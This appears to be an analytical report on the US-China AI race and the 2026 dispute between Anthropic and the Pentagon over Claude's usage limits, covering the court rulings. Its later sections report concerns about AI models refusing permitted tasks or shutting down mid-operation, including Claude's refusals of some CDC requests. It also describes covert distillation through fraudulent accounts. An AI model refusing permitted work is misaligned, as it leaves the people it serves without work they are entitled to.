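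Open weights help other countries too. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. A state with no AI industry can download the open models, so America's lead in models over Iran or Russia may be not much longer than its lead over China.

Chinese companies also learn from American models through distillation, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a published example from 2024, in which researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. The alleged commercial campaigns are far larger. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* relays Anthropic's claim that four Chinese firms used about 49,000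 fraudulent accounts to collect at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude. No one outside Anthropic has verified those counts. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) says a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that several institutions with military links had also used the outputs of American models.

Accounts differ on how much distillation has helped Chinese developers close the gap with the United States. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor among several. SCSP warns that the narrowing doesn't settle how much distillation matters. On Epoch's index, the gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by that November. OpenAI and Anthropic's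 efforts to make distillation harder provide somewhat better evidence. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that Z.ai missed its November target for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of those safeguards. This is one late model and one anonymous source, but it suggests that distillation matters a good deal.

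Copying answers helps a company catch up more than it helps it overtake. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthroughs. How much a rival relies on copying also affects what would happen if American companies slowed down, which is the question tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) want people to ask instead of how many months behind China is. A rival that mostly copies would slow down too, while one with its own chips, data and ideas would keep going.

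Smuggling and theft are harder to measure. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought China the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all China's AI computing power. Part of the evidence is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. CFR reports that US officials also say DeepSeek trained its V4 model on banned Nvidia chips. Stealing the best American model would close the gap in models but not in chips.

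### What could preserve it

The American government is trying to protect its lead by restricting China's access to chips. Chinese companies had got around earlier controls by renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires licences for large amounts of this access. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing power.

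Suppose each new Moonshot model starts out six months behind the American frontier, which keeps advancing steadily. Just before its replacement arrives, Moonshot's best model is 12 months behind if releases are six months apart, and 18 months behind if they are a year apart. So the rule could add half a year to the American lead at its widest, unless other Chinese companies fill the gap. They may try to with cleverer designs. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, four days after the rule took effect, and says it matches models three or four times its size.

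Washington could also undo its own export controls. CFR estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in a year would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028. Epoch's smuggling estimate implies that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so one year of these sales would more than double that total.

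Keeping the best models unreleased prevents rivals from distilling them, because rivals can't collect their answers. The models that found the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December were unreleased, so the American lead may be longer than public tests show. But a company that holds back its best model gives up revenue, and an unreleased model adds nothing to military power unless the armed forces have access to it.

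The United States can probably protect its lead longest by using its extra chips for research. American companies also have more money for this. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But each breakthrough helps only until China learns about it, so the United States would have to keep making new ones.

China has begun to guard its own technology. On 16 October 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported that month in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The controls would cover running a restricted model abroad, but not foreigners using one through a website or app. Open-source exports would get simpler licensing, and technology that is already public would be exempt, so the controls would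 do little to stop the spread of models that Chinese companies have already published. They would matter more if China took the lead in some area of AI and wanted to keep it, because the government would already have a licensing system in place.

### A one-year lead, used slowly and quickly

Suppose State A has a model *L* months before State B has an equally good one. A's armed forces need *a* months to put a new model into regular use, and B's need *b* months. A's forces then have the new capability to themselves for *L* + *b* − *a* months. Cutting a month from A's adoption time lengthens this period as much as adding a month to its lead in models.

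| Case | Model lead | A's adoption time | B's adoption time | Lead in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow leader | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months | None |
| Fast leader | 12 months | 6 months | 12 months | A leads by 18 months |
| Slow leader, average US lead | 7 months | 24 months | 12 months | B leads by 5 months |
| Fast leader, average US lead | 7 months | 6 months | 12 months | A leads by 13 months |

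In the slow case, A spends two years on contracts, security approvals and training. B gets its model in month 12, needs only a year to adopt it, and is ready in month 24, at the same time as A. A's lead in models therefore gives it almost no advantage on the battlefield. The main exception is work that a small team could start on the first day without changing the rest of the military, such as finding flaws in enemy software.

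In the fast case, A's forces are using their model by month 6, while B's forces don't have theirs in use until month 24. If both countries improve their models at the same steady pace, A's forces stay 18 months ahead as long as the model lead and the adoption times don't change.

Neither country fits either case neatly. American forces have already used Claude in a war, but the Pentagon still buys ships and missiles slowly. In testimony to Congress, Kyle Chan said that Chinese policymakers care less about building human-level AI than about spreading AI through manufacturing, research and public services. That approach should give the PLA plenty of engineers and suppliers, but it doesn't show how quickly its officers would trust the resulting systems.

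Even an 18-month lead may be too short to use. B could offset a modest improvement in A's drones by building more of its own, which China could plausibly do. If better software made each of A's drones ten times as effective, B would need 3.2 times as many under the square law, and 18 months might be too short to build them. But A would also have to use its advantage before it expired. The American government would probably be reluctant to start a war with a nuclear-armed country just because its lead was about to expire, so it would be more likely to use the lead to deter an attack on Taiwan or to bargain for something that lasts longer.

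## What were the 2026 disputes between AI firms and the US government?

A lead in AI models does a country's armed forces little good if the military and the models' makers can't agree on how to use them. In 2026 the US government had two kinds of dispute with AI companies. One was over Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for everything the law allows. It led to a ban across the federal government, two lawsuits and two court rulings with opposite results. The other was over new models, whose release the government began to restrict in June.

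The fullest public record of the first dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts neither side contested.

### Anthropic's contract and its two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic passed an 18-month vetting for a top-secret clearance, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to help build AI into the department's work. The military's version, Claude Gov, had looser terms than the commercial one. By January 2026 those terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations.

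The terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", the phrase used in the court papers for what Anthropic describes as fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal decisions, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. Better models could eventually resolve his objection about weapons, but they would strengthen his objection about surveillance.

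Both limits were only contractual promises. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

### The negotiations

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two limits. Between 4 December and 4 March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, discussed the issue by email and exchanged contract drafts.

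Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree about what Anthropic said in December. Michael told the court that at a meeting on the 4th, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. A defence official told The Washington Post that during the talks Michael asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States, and that Amodei replied that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies.

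On 9 January 2026, Hegseth's strategy memo made the demand a general policy through its "any lawful use" term, so Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a rule that covered every supplier.

The accounts also differ over the raid on 3 January, when American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that the forces had used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive then spoke to a software supplier and questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The court papers don't name the operation, but press reports identified it as the raid. The Pentagon treated the executive's comments as a sign that Anthropic might interfere in a future operation. Anthropic said it had never objected to a particular military operation.

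Lin could not tell from the government's records whether the executive had doubted Claude's ability to do the job, the morality of using it, or something else. Neither side disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon, before it took any action against Anthropic, that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

### The ultimatum

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat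 treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and called the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs". A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to seize a veto over military operations. He ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and told every company that does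 business with the military to end all commercial activity with it. Taken literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

Michael wrote a four-page memo justifying the designation afterwards, on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed it the next day. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and said "I think we are very close here", but they did not reach a deal. A Pentagon memo of 5 March gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems, and also banned defence contractors from using them in their work for the department.

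### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government acted against Anthropic, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The deal allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models on classified networks for all lawful purposes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Pentagon had also agreed to two principles much like Anthropic's limits: no mass surveillance of Americans, and human responsibility for the use of force, including by autonomous weapons.

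Anthropic's terms ruled out the two uses whether or not they were legal, but the extracts that OpenAI published from its contract barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. Critics pointed out that the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy. OpenAI replied that the contract referred to the laws and policies in force at signing, so later changes would not loosen the terms.

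OpenAI also relied on technical safeguards. Its models would run only in the cloud, and it would use its own safety systems and involve staff with security clearances. Anthropic had no comparable way to see how the Pentagon used Claude.

After heavy criticism, OpenAI announced extra terms in early March that barred the intentional use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei had dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater" and called much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon said about them "straight up lies". He later apologised for the tone.

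The Pentagon accepted some written limits from another supplier. Outsiders can't fully compare them with those it refused to accept from Anthropic, because neither company has published its whole contract.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Section 3252, which Congress drafted in 2010, covers sensitive national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers a wider range of government purchases. A company challenging an exclusion under the 2018 law must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March.

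| | Section 3252 | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August: the designation was unlawful | 25 September: the exclusion was lawful, by two votes to one |

Anthropic received a lot of outside support in the cases. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists briefs supporting the company from former military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. It lists one brief supporting the government.

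### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and permanently ruled against most of them five months later. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. She relied largely on the government's own statements, including the posts by Trump and Hegseth and a memo in which Michael said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

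The timing also counted against the government. Anthropic's two limits had been in place for two years, but no one at the Pentagon called the company a supply chain risk until after the argument became public.

The government reasonably replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without commenting publicly, and that it wouldn't have kept negotiating after Anthropic's public statements if the dispute had been about speech. Lin thought officials were quietly working towards a deal while making a public example of the company.

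She also rejected the security argument. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Installed models don't change by themselves, and the Pentagon tests each new one before using it.

The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Its lawyers said at a hearing in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't check them as it would check hardware. That difficulty is real, but it applies to every company's models. Lin concluded that only the Pentagon's lack of trust in Anthropic set it apart. She reasoned that asking questions or insisting on particular terms doesn't make a supplier a potential saboteur.

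Hegseth had also skipped several required steps. The government gave Anthropic no notice and no chance to respond, which Lin held violated due process. The law requires the secretary to rule out less drastic measures first, but the government's records contained no discussion of them. The Pentagon's regulations call for a risk assessment by its intelligence chief, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, provided it instead. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for the order that contractors end all business with Anthropic.

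Lin struck down the Section 3252 designation and blocked the government-wide ban, but she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude, as long as it did so lawfully.

Anthropic had estimated that the measures would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue. The government pointed out that the company had kept growing in the spring. Lin gave that growth little weight because her order had suspended the measures by then.

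### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic, refusing on 8 April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's comparison between a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, welcomed the decision as a victory for military readiness. His statement in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* gave the government's position that the military needs full access to any model built into its sensitive systems.

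In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held for the majority that the Pentagon "had ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude by the department or its contractors was the kind of national security risk the 2018 law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes their concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. The majority also rejected the claim that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its views. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she didn't think Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

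### Why the courts disagreed

The wording of the two laws partly explains the difference. Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was a potential "adversary", a word that suggests a foreign spy or a saboteur. The 2018 law refers to "any person", so the Pentagon had less to prove. Anthropic complains that under the majority's reading, the government can exclude a contractor without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, even though Congress's own words show that it had different threats in mind.

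The courts were also judging different actions. Lin reviewed Trump's ban on all federal use of Claude and Hegseth's order to contractors, both of which went far beyond protecting military systems. The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain, which is much easier to defend on security grounds.

Lin's finding that Anthropic has no remote off switch doesn't fully resolve the D.C. Circuit's concern about models shutting down, because a model can also refuse a task as a result of its training, without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The Pentagon's tests should catch many refusals of this kind, but they can't cover every situation that might come up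 in a war.

On free speech, however, the two rulings are hard to reconcile, because both courts were considering the same dispute under the same First Amendment. Lin viewed the government's actions as punishment of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit's majority viewed them as a judgment about risk that the defence secretary was entitled to make.

### The position after the rulings

The D.C. Circuit's decision lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin's decision allows other agencies to use Claude and lets defence contractors do unrelated business with Anthropic. It isn't always clear which work is unrelated. The Justice Department said that the Section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon security system, though the Pentagon could forbid this separately (*Developments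 in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*). CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, says the D.C. Circuit's ruling has made contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that had favoured the government.

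### Continued use of Anthropic's models

The government never stopped using Anthropic's technology altogether. American forces relied on Claude in the war with Iran, which began the day after Trump's order. In April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which offered its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. The company had briefed senior officials on Mythos beforehand and later gave government partners access to it.

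On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. News reports around that time said NASA and the NSA had begun to deploy the model. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so one branch of the department was reportedly adopting an Anthropic model while the department's lawyers defended its decision to exclude the company.

Lin saw this collaboration as evidence that the government didn't believe Anthropic was a saboteur. The government could have answered that a model might be safe enough to look for software flaws but not to plan air strikes, which is more dangerous. But Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain the collaboration.

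### Restrictions on new models

In the Pentagon dispute, the government wanted to use Claude more freely than Anthropic would allow. From June it also tried to limit how freely companies could offer their models to others. An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement.

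But the government soon turned to compulsory powers. On 12 June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which normally restrict what American companies can supply to foreigners. Customers regained access on 1 July.

OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without being ordered to. But it had just seen a competitor lose its two best products for 19 days, and may not have felt free to refuse. An October analysis in Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice, despite what the executive order said. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about how the framework worked.

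## Do such disputes come from the situation or from the people?

In its 2026 disputes with AI companies, the US government insisted on having the final say over a technology it didn't own. Perhaps any government would do this to a company that controlled something so useful. Or a different defence secretary and a different chief executive might have signed a contract in January, and few people outside the Pentagon would have heard about it.

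If the situation causes these disputes, they will keep happening whoever is in office, and the United States may often struggle to use its lead in AI models. An election or a resignation could end them if the people involved are the cause.

### Why a state might not share power

Ben Thompson set out the best-known version of the structural account in Stratechery, within days of Trump's ban. The economics writer Noah Smith developed it in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* Their argument goes roughly like this:

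1. A state will not tolerate an independent group inside its borders that has enough power to defeat or ignore it.
2. AI may become that powerful, and private companies own the leading models.
3. The state will therefore bring those companies under its control, whoever runs them and whoever runs the government.

Thompson begins with a remark by Amodei, who compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson argues that if a private company had invented nuclear weapons and then tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have had a strong incentive to destroy it. If Amodei's comparison is right, he thinks, the government will either destroy Anthropic or remove Amodei unless the company lets Congress and the president decide how to use its models.

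Smith reaches the same conclusion from the state's monopoly on force. A state that a private militia could defeat would no longer be able to make laws or protect anyone, which is why Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owner, Smith writes, its chief executive would be "the Emperor of Earth". Although he is a friend of Amodei's and dislikes Hegseth's style, he takes the government's side and tells AI companies that they have "no third option" besides trying to overthrow the nation-state or submitting to it.

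The history of nuclear weapons supports the first premise but suggests there are more than two options. In 1946, Congress made the federal government the owner of the country's fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. Companies such as General Electric and Union Carbide still ran many of the plants under contract. The government got control through a law that applied to every company, without destroying any of them.

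Thompson also concedes that today's models are "obviously not yet so powerful" that they could challenge the American armed forces. This is a big concession because the Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about current models. On his account, the government must have been acting early against what it expected AI companies to become.

Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, objects that Thompson slips from predicting what a powerful state will do to telling people to accept it. That is a fair criticism of the essay, but it doesn't show that the prediction is false, since a state's actions can be both predictable and unjustified.

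### What officials would have to believe

This argument depends less on whether AI is decisive than on whether officials think it is. A model that could overthrow the government would cause no dispute if officials thought it was a toy, and a much weaker one could cause a bitter dispute if they thought it would soon decide wars. The stalemate with Iran therefore counts against the structural account only if it changed officials' minds about AI.

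Officials wouldn't have to be certain, either. Suppose one of them thinks that losing control of the country to an AI company would be 50 times as bad as wrecking the company now. If wrecking it would remove the danger, she should do so whenever she puts the chance of losing control above 2 per cent. But if she thinks wrecking it would also add two percentage points to the chance of an equally bad defeat by China, her threshold doubles to 4 per cent. So a government that believes AI is decisive has reason both to control its AI companies and to keep them healthy.

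There is some evidence that officials think of AI in this way. CIA director John Ratcliffe said it would "not be misplaced" to compare AI's capabilities to digital nuclear weapons, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. But he said so months after the ban, when officials had seen what Mythos could do. When Hegseth met Amodei in February, he compared Amodei's company to Raytheon, which doesn't tell the military how to use its missiles. Raytheon is a supplier and no threat to the state, so Hegseth seems to have thought that a contractor was overstepping its role.

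Michael gave a different reason in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026). After learning that Anthropic had asked Palantir about Claude's part in the Maduro raid, he wondered what would happen if the software refused to work during the next operation and left American forces at risk. He said that when he told Hegseth, it was "a whoa moment for the whole leadership", because the Pentagon depended on one company and had no alternative.

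This explanation is also structural, since any defence official might worry about relying on a single supplier that could object to a mission. But it requires much less than Thompson's argument. Claude only has to be useful and hard to replace, even if nobody believes that AI will decide wars or that Anthropic could ever challenge the army.

The Internet Governance Project explains why the Pentagon came to depend most on the most cautious AI company. Anthropic was the first lab to deploy its models on classified networks. Claude was good at careful analysis and could run on a customer's own servers without sending data elsewhere. The qualities Anthropic had developed in the name of safety, privacy and reliability were also the ones the intelligence agencies needed. As a result, the company most likely to refuse a military request was also the one whose refusal would do the most damage.

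### Hegseth, Michael and Amodei

According to the personality-based account, the Pentagon and Anthropic could have settled their differences, but the people in charge turned them into a fight. Axios spoke to people on both sides in March and reported that many at Anthropic or advising Amodei believed they had been "within inches" of a deal that should have satisfied everyone. Almost everyone else involved in the talks said that without Hegseth and Amodei, Claude would have become the military's default AI. In Axios's view, any agreement would need "marriage-counselor-level mediation" between the two men.

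Michael made the dispute worse in public. After Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, Michael called him a liar with a "God complex" who wanted to control the military personally, Fortune (2026) reports. In the last minutes of the talks, according to The Decoder, Michael heard that Amodei was meeting with his leadership team and needed more time. Hegseth announced the designation at 5:14 p.m., 14 minutes after the deadline. A phone call might not have saved the deal, since Trump had already announced his ban, but the needs of the state don't easily explain the haste. Rinehart (2026) points out in *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War* that Hegseth's January memo gave the department 180 days to put its new terms into contracts, but Hegseth designated Anthropic after 53.

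Some of this evidence is weak. Axios's sources are anonymous, and people who want to revive a deal have a reason to say that only two difficult men stand in the way. A source familiar with Hegseth's thinking told Axios that there was nothing to discuss unless Anthropic accepted any lawful use, which was the Pentagon's rule for all its suppliers. The private emails were much friendlier than the public posts. Judge Lin, in her order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, called the negotiations "staid and respectful". If personal dislike drove the dispute, either it was mostly Hegseth's or Michael kept his own out of his emails to Amodei.

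The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) concludes from the emails that the real issue was who decides how the military uses frontier AI, a question on which even polite people could fail to agree.

Dean Ball, who wrote much of Trump's AI Action Plan while working at the White House, thinks a new appointment started the dispute. In an interview published by the Hoover Institution (2026), he says the Trump administration renewed Anthropic's limits in the summer of 2025. He says Michael then took office in the autumn, read the contracts and decided the Pentagon couldn't accept them. If so, one man's arrival changed the policy. But The Decoder reports that Michael started in May, two months before the Pentagon made its $200 million agreement with Anthropic. The Pentagon's AI office came under his authority only in August, which may explain why he didn't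 object sooner.

Lin's ruling is better evidence than the anonymous quotes, because she had the government's own records. She concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising them. However, the appeals court in Washington accepted a more ordinary motive. In Judge Katsas's view, the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). An official with no grudge against Amodei could have the same fear about any supplier that had refused the Pentagon's terms.

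The government's other decisions about AI also seem to depend more on particular people than on fixed state interests. In April 2025, the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling one of its chips to China. It lifted the ban in July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump in the Oval Office. In May 2026, Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks helped persuade him to scrap a draft order requiring safety reviews of new models. By June, the government was imposing the heaviest controls the industry had ever faced. The Philadelphia Inquirer says such decisions followed "whim and influence" more than any stated principles.

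Officials can reverse a policy for reasons other than whim. In mid-July, the Air Force told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September. Within a month, it told them they could ignore the instruction for now. The second letter said the guidance might change again depending on the court cases, so some of the confusion came from the law. Mythos had also become more useful to the government in the meantime, and a sensible official might have reversed the instruction for that reason alone.

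### Party and ideology

Noahpinion says the easiest way to look at the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is as "a standard American partisan food-fight". Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth complained of its "sanctimonious rhetoric" about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has influenced many AI safety researchers. He promised to replace Claude with a "more patriotic service". In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei said the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because it hadn't supported Trump and had backed AI regulation.

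The partisan explanation falls somewhere between the personal and structural ones. Another Republican with Hegseth's politics but a different temperament might have done the same thing, while a Democratic government might have left Anthropic alone and gone after a company it disliked. One of Smith's readers worried that a Democratic president could use the same designation against SpaceX and Palantir.

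The partisan account doesn't easily explain why Trump's Pentagon made an agreement with Anthropic in July 2025, when the company's politics were already publicly known. Anthropic wasn't unusual, either. Ball points out that Democratic donors run many AI companies, and Altman had supported Democrats for years before OpenAI signed its deal with the Pentagon. But Altman also gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump group in 2025. If politics mattered, loyalty to Trump may have mattered more than views on social issues.

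Axios describes a possible compromise in which Anthropic could agree to terms on lawful use and arrange a donation to Trump Accounts, the government's savings accounts for children. The donation would have nothing to do with surveillance or autonomous weapons, so if it would really have helped, officials weren't only worried about control of a military technology.

Support for each side didn't follow party lines very closely. Ball, a former Trump adviser, backed Anthropic in court, as did other people who usually agree with the administration about technology. There is some sign of a partisan split among the judges. President Biden appointed Lin, according to AP's *Judge* (2026), and Trump appointed the two judges who ruled against Anthropic in Washington, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the judge who dissented there,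 Karen LeCraft Henderson, was appointed by a Republican, George H. W. Bush.

Rinehart describes a cultural divide that goes beyond party politics. People at the Pentagon talk about command, law and missions, while people at Anthropic talk about alignment, testing and technical uncertainty, and each side takes the other's language as a sign of bad faith. A Democratic general might also resent a software company that wanted to discuss the limits of his orders. Smith suspects that Anthropic was worried less about Trump's policies than about the military accidentally teaching AI to be hostile to people. If so, Amodei was partly arguing about what kind of AI the world would end up with, while Hegseth thought the dispute was about who commands the armed forces.

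### Why punish only Anthropic?

The Pentagon punished Anthropic on the same day that it reached a deal with OpenAI, and it soon brought in Elon Musk's xAI as well. This is weaker evidence against the structural account than it seems, because the Pentagon asked every supplier for the same terms, and a state that wants obedience doesn't need to punish companies that obey. Michael said he wanted all the leading models on "the same exact terms" because he needed more than one supplier, which is what an official worried about dependence would want.

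It is much worse for Thompson's version. Wiblin asks what the government would have done if it had really decided that AI companies were building something like private nuclear weapons. He thinks it would have:

- dealt with the whole industry, and not just the company that had done most to warn it of the danger;
- made rules to stop careless companies from building dangerous models and to stop designs from leaking to China;
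- proposed new laws to Congress;
- tried to keep AI researchers on its side.

In March 2026 it was doing none of this. OpenAI and xAI would be just as dangerous after signing a contract with looser terms, and signing one wouldn't have made Anthropic any less powerful. Anthropic would still have owned its models and any superintelligence it later built, and it would still have employed its share of the world's best AI researchers. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to give up two promises about how the military would use Claude, and neither affected whether the company could one day rival the state.

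But Wiblin recorded his reply on 25 March, and the government has since done some of the things on his list. In June it set up a framework for testing new models before release. It later told executives from the largest AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that it would check whether new models could help to make biological weapons or break into nuclear command networks. This is closer to how a state would behave if it feared the technology itself. But the government exempted open models, including many Chinese ones. One executive told the New York Times that this made no sense because open models could be just as dangerous. The first company affected by the new controls was again Anthropic. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, complained that the government had loosened its controls on China and then used export controls on AI for the first time "to blast an American company".

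So Thompson's argument explains the government's behaviour from June better than the ban in February. Mythos is the most likely reason for the change. Officials told the New York Times that its abilities had "spooked" people inside the administration, which suggests that those people had come to share some of Thompson's expectations about the power of AI.

### Why keep using the product?

American forces used Claude in Iran within a day of Trump's order. The NSA later used Mythos to test the military's own defences and look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. One former official said that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament". Another said "panic set in" when the Pentagon realised it had barred itself from what could be the most powerful new cyberweapon in history.

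Dependence explains this best. Agencies that needed Anthropic's models kept using them regardless of what their political leaders said in public, and the Pentagon replaced Claude where it could. By the end of the summer, officials said they had removed it from nearly all the systems that had used the military version, including Maven. They kept Mythos where they had no good substitute.

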